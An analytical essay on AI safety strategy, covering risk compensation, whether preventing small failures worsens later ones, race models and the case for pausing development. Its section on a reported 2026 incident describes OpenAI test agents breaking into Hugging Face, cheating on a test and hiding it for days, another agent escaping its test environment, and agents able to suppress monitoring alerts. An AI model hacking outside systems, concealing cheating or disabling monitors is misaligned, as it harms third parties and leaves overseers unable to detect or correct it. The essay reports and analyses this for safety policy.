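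Most of this argument was about whether human feedback made AI more useful, and so attracted money. Risk compensation is the narrower claim that companies release a system because it has become safer. One commenter came close to this claim by suggesting that human feedback might do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on whether they can prevent bad answers. If so, human feedback could have raised D even if it had added little to the model's abilities. Nobody in the discussion had data on this.

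Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is logically right, but the participants estimated how many weeks ChatGPT had accelerated AI without estimating how much human feedback had reduced F, so we can't tell from their figures whether the method lowered or raised the total risk.

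### How do developers trade safety against usefulness?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less by choosing them. It also recommends measuring this trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use, for instance by comparing systems that reason in a form people can read with systems that don't. But a safe design that performs better is a more attractive product, which gives developers one less reason to delay deploying it.

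Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry, who balances safety against usefulness. It argues that capability research can increase such a developer's safety budget, because a more useful system leaves more usefulness to trade for safety. The same reasoning implies that a developer with a safer system can trade some of that safety for usefulness, which is risk compensation. But Redwood Research warns that the model is a poor guide in some situations, where the political feasibility of a safety measure may not depend mainly on how much usefulness is lost.

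Some developers may respond more to their rivals than to the risk itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development react mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, a safety technique may encourage wider use more at a company that is behind than at one that is ahead. But an idealised game is limited evidence about companies with lawyers, investors and safety teams.

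A safety technique can also raise the risk without making anyone more reckless. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that safety research slows the cautious companies that adopt it, while reckless companies ignore it and gain ground. As an invented example, suppose that a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent if the cautious one does and 20 per cent if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 12 per cent. A new technique then halves the cautious company's risk to 2 per cent but slows it down. The total risk rises if the cautious company's chance of being first falls below about 44 per cent.

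This argument applies only if the technique is expensive, whereas risk compensation is strongest when the technique is cheap. Researchers who reduce the safety tax therefore make cautious companies less likely to fall behind, but they may also encourage everyone to deploy AI more widely.

These works explain why a safety result might change a release decision, but they don't establish how often it does. A better test would compare companies' behaviour before and after they adopt a technique. Releasing systems sooner, giving the systems access to more sensitive tools or dropping other precautions would be evidence of compensation, especially if similar companies without the technique did not do the same. Researchers would also need to know which releases companies had postponed or cancelled, and companies rarely have a reason to publish that information.

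### Can more risk leave people better off?

A technique that raises the total risk may still do more good than harm, because people also benefit from wider use. If each deployment brings a benefit B when we ignore the possibility of catastrophe, and a catastrophe causes a loss L, the expected net benefit is

D × (B − F × L).

In the first illustration, D rose from 0.30 to 0.75 while F fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and the total risk rose by a quarter. The net benefit nevertheless rises if L is less than 60 times B. For an ordinary product, a loss that large would be unusual. For an existential catastrophe it would be a very low estimate, since the loss includes everyone's lives and, on many views, those of future generations. (If L is more than 20 times B, people would be better off if nobody deployed the system at all, even with the new technique.)

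A safer technique could not leave a company worse off if the company bore the whole loss, judged the risk correctly and had no rivals, because it could always deploy as before. In the single-company model above, the company takes on more risk because it expects to gain. AI companies don't meet these conditions. They would bear only a small part of the loss, they may overestimate how much a technique has helped, and each may deploy more because it expects its rivals to do so.

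Governments can act on D as well as F, for example by limiting the capability of the systems companies may deploy until independent tests justify raising the limit. In the illustration, holding D at 0.45 would keep half the gain in safety and still allow more deployment than before. However, the formula treats every failure as equally bad. If later failures do more damage, when more people depend on the system, a limit based on the formula would be too loose.

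## Does preventing small AI failures make later ones worse?

A safety measure can raise the risk of catastrophe even if it doesn't lead anyone to deploy more AI. If it prevents a failure while AI systems are still weak, the first failure may come later, when they are powerful enough to do far more damage. People may also miss a lesson they would have learned from the small failure. The argument about delay is strongest if failure is almost inevitable, but the argument about lessons doesn't need that assumption.

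### The doomed climber

In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, and a fall from higher up could kill her instead of breaking a few bones. They think it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

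AI could be in the same position. If a failure is certain and would do more damage once AI is more powerful, then safety measures that delay it until then do harm.

Cappelen and his co-authors also give a "non-deterministic" version, which allows for luck. The climber might land on a pillow or a spike, and a more powerful AI might help people build better defences. This version still assumes that a failure will occur, but the other premises concern only what people should expect. The more powerful they expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go. With safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful at that point. And people shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse.

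Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would work. They don't object to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. Maintenance checklists may have encouraged larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel outweigh that.

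### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Using powerful AI to improve safety may not help enough, because even if its abilities to protect and to harm are evenly matched on average, its ability to harm will sometimes be greater, and later lapses do more damage.

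Mitigation means limiting the damage from a failure, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think it faces the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Mitigation may also make the date of the failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if damage is the square of the stage AI has reached, a failure that is sure to happen at stage 5 does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to happen at stage 2 or stage 8 does 34 on average.

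They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be worth providing. The handles would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Some AI safeguards look more like handles than chalk. For example, a reliable way to shut down a system could prevent some failures and limit the damage from others.

Holists look beyond the first failure. Some think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, a claim Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on. Another holist reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as large, but it is still the right thing to do. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but reply that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that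 destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself.

The terrorist example reveals that the climber analogy assumes the first failure ends the process. The climber's fall ends her climb, so the chalk affects only how high she is when she falls. An AI failure might not end development. If a company would have repaired its system and carried on as before, preventing the failure doesn't make the next one worse. The early failure protects people only if it stops development or changes how developers go about it.

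The third holist reply is that people learn from failure, and may learn more from a serious one than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This seems too quick, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, whereas AI developers keep their capabilities and repair the flaw. The repair is itself a safety measure, so anyone who applied the argument after each failure would have to oppose every repair that made development safer. Cappelen and colleagues also admit they have no decisive answer to someone who expects a severe first failure to end all climbing when a mild one would not, though they find this view naive.

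### What if failure is not certain?

Philosophers disagree about whether people can avoid a catastrophic failure. In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examined four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve something that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful. One critic defended another possibility, that people align powerful AI with human values. In their reply, the three maintained several objections, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals.

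A simple model with invented figures shows how much depends on this dispute. AI passes through three stages, and a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. Each stage has the same chance of failure, which safety measures lower, and the first failure ends development. In the middle column, AI that gets through all three stages stays safe, while in the last column it fails afterwards and does 100 units of damage.

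| Chance of failure at each stage | Expected damage if failure is avoidable | Expected damage if failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 28 |
| 20% | 14.6 | 66 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 91 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 96 |

As Cappelen and colleagues argue, every improvement in safety makes things worse when failure is certain. When failure is avoidable, moderate improvements can still do harm, but large ones help. If developers start with a 90 per cent chance of failure at each stage, they have to reduce it to below about 2.5 per cent to lower the expected damage. If they start at 20 per cent, any improvement helps.

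As with wider use of a safer system, a measure helps only if it cuts the probability of failure by a larger factor than it raises the damage. If the later failure would be 100 times as bad, the measure has to cut that probability by more than 99 per cent. So if damage grows quickly and safety improves slowly, preventing small failures can do more harm than good even when a later failure isn't certain.

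Reducing the chance of failure can increase the expected damage only if the first failure stops development. If developers carry on after every failure, and the chance of failure is the same at each stage, the expected damage in the example is 111 times that chance (1 + 10 + 100). Any reduction in the chance then reduces the expected damage.

### Is halting development also chalk?

A commenter on Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper objected that the main safety measure people advocate is to pause or halt AI development. Halting is like persuading the climber to come down. It keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so it doesn't fit the premise that safety measures make the first failure happen at a higher level of power. Cappelen and colleagues could accept most of this objection, since they mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of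 their view. Their argument is against measures that make it easier to continue developing AI.

Another commenter pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. If companies will build more capable AI even without measures that prevent small failures, withholding those measures may not keep them at a stage where failures do less harm.

A halt may also be very hard to achieve. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) rejects the proposal to build only AI that is no more capable than the systems of 2010, because the safety tax would be too high. More capable systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway. Someone who accepts the climber argument but can't bring about a halt can only hope that an early failure will make people stop or change course.

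### When small failures lead to corrections

Small failures can make later ones less likely without stopping development, because they show people what to fix. Suppose that an early failure has a probability of 0.8. A late, much more serious failure has a probability of 0.2 if the early one occurs and people respond to it, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The probability of a late failure is then

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26.

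A safety measure that cuts the probability of an early failure to 0.2 changes this to

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44.

The measure prevents most early failures but raises the probability of a late one by 18 percentage points. The whole increase comes from losing the lessons those early failures would have taught. Nothing in this example is certain to fail, and the measure doesn't make AI more powerful.

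The measure may also directly reduce the chance of late failures, for example if the same monitoring works on more powerful systems. To offset the lost lessons, it would have to cut the probability of a late failure by about 41 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.26. A company that tests a new safeguard only on today's systems can't tell whether it would achieve that reduction.

Preventing the early failure may still be right if that failure is bad enough in itself. If the measure has no direct benefit later, it still reduces total expected harm when an early failure does more than 30 per cent as much harm as a late one. An embarrassing data leak is far below that threshold if the late failure is an existential catastrophe.

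It will be hard to tell from past failures whether this correction happens, because early and late failures can share a cause. Suppose that half of all futures are hard. In hard futures, an early failure has a 90 per cent chance of happening and cuts the probability of a late one from 80 to 40 per cent. In easy futures, an early failure has a 30 per cent chance of happening and cuts the probability of a late one from 20 to 10 per cent. Overall, a late failure then occurs in 32.5 per cent of futures with an early failure, but in only 27.5 per cent of futures without an early failure. Early failures therefore look harmful, even though they halve the later risk in both kinds of future.

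Correction also requires people to survive the failure and keep control. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that whether they could do so is central to a dispute between two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time to improve safety step by step. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential catastrophe. Both could be partly right. Small failures might teach people a great deal before AI becomes powerful enough to make an unrecoverable mistake, but the lessons would help only if people acted on them in time.

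### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see what its models could do in a cybersecurity test, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later described the attack to a Senate subcommittee. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, about 700 of which took part. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

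According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The attack was therefore far too small to count as a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, but it was serious enough to frighten people. That makes it a useful test of whether a small failure leads to corrections.

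Smaller incidents before the attack had not been enough to prevent it. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed such signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether or not he is right, the company had at least two opportunities to learn from smaller failures before the attack.

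OpenAI did much more afterwards. Its plan included tighter security for its research systems, monitoring of its models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. Yet on 20 September, after the company had tightened security, another agent escaped from its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing automatically stopped the training run, which continued for two more hours. In the earlier incident, the agents had been active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so the response may have become faster, but two such different incidents are weak evidence of a trend.

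In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Outsiders have put more of the blame on people. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), noted that humans had decided to switch off the safeguards.

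These explanations are compatible, but they call for different fixes. Better isolation would make an escape harder without changing how the models behave when a task is difficult. Better training might not help if managers keep taking risks with models they know to be dangerous. A small failure lowers the later risk only to the extent that people find the right cause and fix it.

### Did the attack change the rules?

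Officials and politicians cited the attack repeatedly in the following months, but not everything that happened afterwards was a response to it.

| Action in 2026 | When | Was it a response to the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework for AI legislation | March | No, it came first |
| OpenAI's plan of action | August | Yes |
| Senate inquiries and hearing | September | Yes |
| Voluntary accord between President Trump and AI companies | September | Unclear |
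| California's subpoena and lawsuit | September to November | Yes |
| New House caucus on AI safety | November | Unclear |

Investigators acted fairly quickly. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, opened an investigation and later chaired the hearing where Painter testified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to Hawley. A day earlier, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI for an order barring it and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission.

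California was already monitoring whether AI companies complied with its laws, but it opened a formal investigation into this incident. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. No court has tested his allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

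In early December, Congress still had not agreed on what a federal law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The leading proposals included independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory reporting of incidents. Some lawmakers also wanted companies to keep the ability to stop their systems after a breach. The September accord calls for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary.

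*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to help assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. It also describes a revised version of a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting. Democrats, many of whom want stronger rules, had won control of both chambers and would take over in January.

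It is hard to say how much of this the attack caused. The public was also arguing about the pace of AI development, and a scandal involving the chip company Nvidia had made some lawmakers more determined to regulate the industry. The attack clearly led to investigations and to changes at OpenAI. Its effect on the law was still uncertain five months later, and nobody has shown that it made a much worse failure less likely.

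### Can people learn without the harm?

Hiding failures can have the same effect on later risk as preventing them, because nobody responds to a failure they don't know about. In the earlier example, suppose that a company hides three quarters of the early failures and a hidden failure leads to no corrections. The probability of a late failure rises from 26 to 44 per cent, as it would if the company had prevented those failures, but people still suffer the early harm.

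A near miss is an incident that could have done damage but didn't, perhaps because a safeguard worked. It can provide the lesson of a failure without the harm. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that an investigated near miss leads to the same corrections as an actual failure.

| What the company does | Probability of early failure | Probability of late failure |
|---|---|---|
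| Lets early failures happen and responds to all of them | 80% | 26% |
| Hides three quarters of them | 80% | 44% |
| Prevents three quarters of them and investigates none of the near misses | 20% | 44% |
| Prevents three quarters of them and investigates half of the near misses | 20% | 35% |
| Prevents three quarters of them and investigates all of the near misses | 20% | 26% |

A company that investigates every near miss keeps the benefit of prevention and still learns from failures. The argument that prevention deprives people of lessons is therefore a reason to record and study what safeguards catch, not a reason to let AI systems cause damage.

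The Hugging Face attack could perhaps have been a near miss. OpenAI says in its technical report that the monitoring it uses for its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If it had used that monitoring during the test and stopped the agents in time, investigators could have learned about the cheating and the attempts to conceal it without a break-in at another company.

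It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on it. Unlike the attack, the incidents in May and early July did not bring in senators or a state attorney general. So a near miss may lead to fewer corrections than assumed in the table, unless the company has to report it to someone with the power to demand changes.

Much of the dispute about the attack has been over information. California says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. If only a third of early failures in the example became known, and only those led to corrections, the probability of a late failure would be 42 per cent. That overstates the effect of secrecy, since OpenAI can learn from incidents it keeps private, though regulators and rivals that may be making the same mistakes can't.

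Hawley also accused OpenAI of giving the independent investigators of the attack too little information, so that they had a limited view of what led to it and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

A company can also miss its own failures. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that they are behaving better or that they are concealing more. Developers could test the monitoring by planting incidents, much as they can test inspectors by planting flaws.

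Mandatory reporting would help with the incidents companies find, but it could discourage them from looking. Bonta used OpenAI's own published findings against it in his complaint, and a rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safest to investigate less. A reporting law could reduce this problem by limiting penalties for promptly reported incidents and punishing concealment much more heavily. It would also need to cover near misses, because a company that has to report only actual damage can withhold most of what its safeguards catch.

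## Does slowing AI development lower the risk or move it to other developers?

Companies need time to learn from failures, and those in a race have little. A company could slow down to get more time, but a less careful rival might then build the most powerful system first. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the gain in safety outweighs the harm from letting that rival get ahead.

### How a race makes several failures more likely

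Competitive pressure is a shared cause of rushed training, weak testing and early release. A company that pauses on its own may leave other developers under as much pressure as before.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this using a simple model from Carlsmith. In the model, safety research extends the range of systems that developers can handle safely, capability research raises the highest level of capability that any system has reached, and risk evaluation tracks both. Developers who race move on from each level of capability sooner, so researchers have less time to study systems at that level. Fierce competition also gives developers a reason to assign more of their people and AI systems to capabilities and fewer to safety.

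Some effects of an AI race make the race harder to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

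### A model of the race

Several later models build on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. A number of teams (n) compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's score is

score = capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

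Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more than dropping precautions when µ is high. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

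s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, but the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from Armstrong and his co-authors' formulas.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
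|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

Extra competitors usually raise the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. A team then takes risks only if it is weak, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

More information can also raise the risk. When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Without that information, two strong teams with similar capabilities would both have been more careful.

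Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in this model. For two teams that know everything, with µ at 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. Merging would also reduce the number of competitors.

The model leaves out a lot that matters for a slowdown. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't pause, watch what its rivals do and start again. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

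### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed the weaker of two competitors to win by luck. In their model, the chance that a state beats its rival is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the winner is random. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent.

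This changes the conclusion about information. Knowing both sides' capabilities can still lead close rivals to race recklessly, but it can also show a state that it is too far behind to bother racing. In one example, the first effect outweighs the second only when small leads are very decisive (m above about 6). Below that level, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues give illustrate their model but hardly test it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race that better information might have prevented. But the Americans learned the truth in 1961 and kept building, reaching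 more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so misinformation can't have been the only cause of the buildup.

In a version of the model where the loser can also cause a disaster, for example because each side runs dangerous tests along the way, states take even less care because each controls a smaller part of the total risk. AI probably resembles this version more than the original, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race.

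### When does a pause move the risk?

In an invented example, only the first developer to build a very powerful system can cause a catastrophe. A careful developer has a 5 per cent risk of failure and a careless one has a 15 per cent risk. The careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of being first, so the total risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%.

| What happens | Chance that the careful developer is first | Failure risks (careful, careless) | Total risk |
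|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 60% | 5%, 15% | 9% |
| The careful developer pauses alone | 30% | 5%, 15% | 12% |
| Both slow down | 60% | 3%, 9% | 5.4% |
| Both agree to slow down, but the careless one cheats | 30% | 3%, 15% | 11.4% |

The unilateral pause raises the risk even though neither developer has become more dangerous. The joint slowdown lowers the risk because it gives both developers time to make their systems safer without either gaining on the other.

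In the second row, the careful developer is assumed to gain nothing from its pause, which is pessimistic. If the pause lowered its failure risk to 3 per cent, the total would fall as long as it kept at least a 50 per cent chance of being first. But even if the pause made its system completely safe, the total would rise if its chance of being first fell below 40 per cent.

The careless developer might also change its behaviour. Once it is ahead, it may feel able to test more thoroughly. At odds of 30 to 70, the pause lowers the total risk if the careless developer's risk falls below about 10.7 per cent. But it might instead rush because it sees a chance to win. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent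 had. This suggests that developers might copy each other's restraint as well as their recklessness. However, unsafe choices in the experiment increased only the participant's own risk of a setback, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

The total risk also depends on who pauses. If the careless developer paused alone and the odds moved to 80 to 20, it would fall to 7 per cent. But careful developers are probably the most willing to pause.

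### Would a rival state follow?

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for two states. They assumed that each state can race or pause, and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. Both may race, both may pause, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. In a fourth situation, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

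In a simplified version with invented odds, the leader and the laggard can decide differently. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If only one state races, its chance of winning rises to 95 per cent if it is the leader or 40 per cent if it is the laggard. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

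| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | What the states do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.9 to 2.3 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
| Above 2.3 | Both pause | 0% |

The laggard is harder to persuade because racing doubles its chance of winning, from 20 to 40 per cent. In the middle row, the leader's pause still lowers the risk, unlike the careful developer's pause in the previous example. Pausing makes the leader's system safe, when it would otherwise have been as dangerous as its rival's.

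A leader may also be able to make the laggard prefer pausing to racing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Suppose a laggard that pauses and loses the race receives benefits worth 0.3. Pausing is then worth 0.44 to it and racing at most 0.34, so it should pause even if it doesn't fear a catastrophe. But it has to trust the leader to keep its promise after winning.

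Roussel and colleagues think a joint moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until somebody shows it to be safe. These are reasonable signs of public concern, but they don't show how the American government weighs the danger against the benefits of winning, and they show even less about the Chinese government. Two of the preprint's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

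A pause by the leader can also backfire by letting a rival catch up. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. But a laggard close behind a bitter enemy may already be cutting corners, and letting it catch up can then lower the shared risk. A leader that doesn't know how hostile its rival is can't tell from this model whether pausing would help.

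### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

Another objection applies even if every developer stops. Chips may keep improving during a pause, and researchers may keep having ideas, so development could leap forward when the pause ends.

Suppose better chips and methods together let developers triple the effective size of their largest training run each year. If a two-year limit on larger runs ended all at once, the next run could be nine times as large as the last. Without the limit, developers would first have built a system three times as large and could have learned from its failures.

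In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) worries more about who could use the stored hardware. Slowing AI could do harm if it created a "hardware overhang", an abundance of cheap, powerful computers for running AI. More organisations could then build a superintelligence, including some without the money for a safety team, and regulators would find it harder to watch them all.

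He would prefer to slow hardware as well, although chip manufacturers have strong incentives not to. He thinks it would be more feasible to allow only trustworthy organisations access to large amounts of hardware. He also considers having the largest companies buy the best hardware as early as possible, so that a well-funded and visible company develops advanced AI first, but this might speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research.

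A government could also raise the limit in stages, so that developers still built and studied the intermediate systems. A jump after a pause would normally bring AI only to about where it would have been without the pause, and researchers would have done more safety research in the meantime. The objection is strong against a long pause that ends suddenly, especially if researchers can learn little from existing systems, but much weaker against a gradual slowdown.

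The amount of safety research a pause would allow is very uncertain. McAleese guessed that the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence was 50 per cent in 2022 and that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, a two-year pause would lower the risk by two points, and a jump that made the new systems only slightly more dangerous would cancel that reduction.

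Delay also exposes people to other dangers for longer. McAleese estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, far less than the one percentage point by which alignment research reduces risk. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies are a stronger reason not to delay indefinitely, because he estimates their combined risk this century at around 8 per cent.

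### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several companies slowed part of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After another agent escaped in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

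Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. An important difference, he noted, was that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Employees of the leading companies also published an open letter about pacing the frontier, which means slowing the most advanced development without stopping it.

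Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He worried that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and that more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

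The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek coordination with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

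Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Meta's delay shows that a company can postpone a release without an agreement, but not that every company would. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that his administration, like other critics of regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors. A pause by American companies alone could have this effect, but the objection is weaker against limits that also apply to those competitors.

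### Anthropic's changing commitment

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is for a company to promise a unilateral pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The displacement example partly supports this condition, because a pause does less harm if the developer keeps its lead. But if every company adopts it, none will pause in a close race, when competitive pressure is probably strongest.

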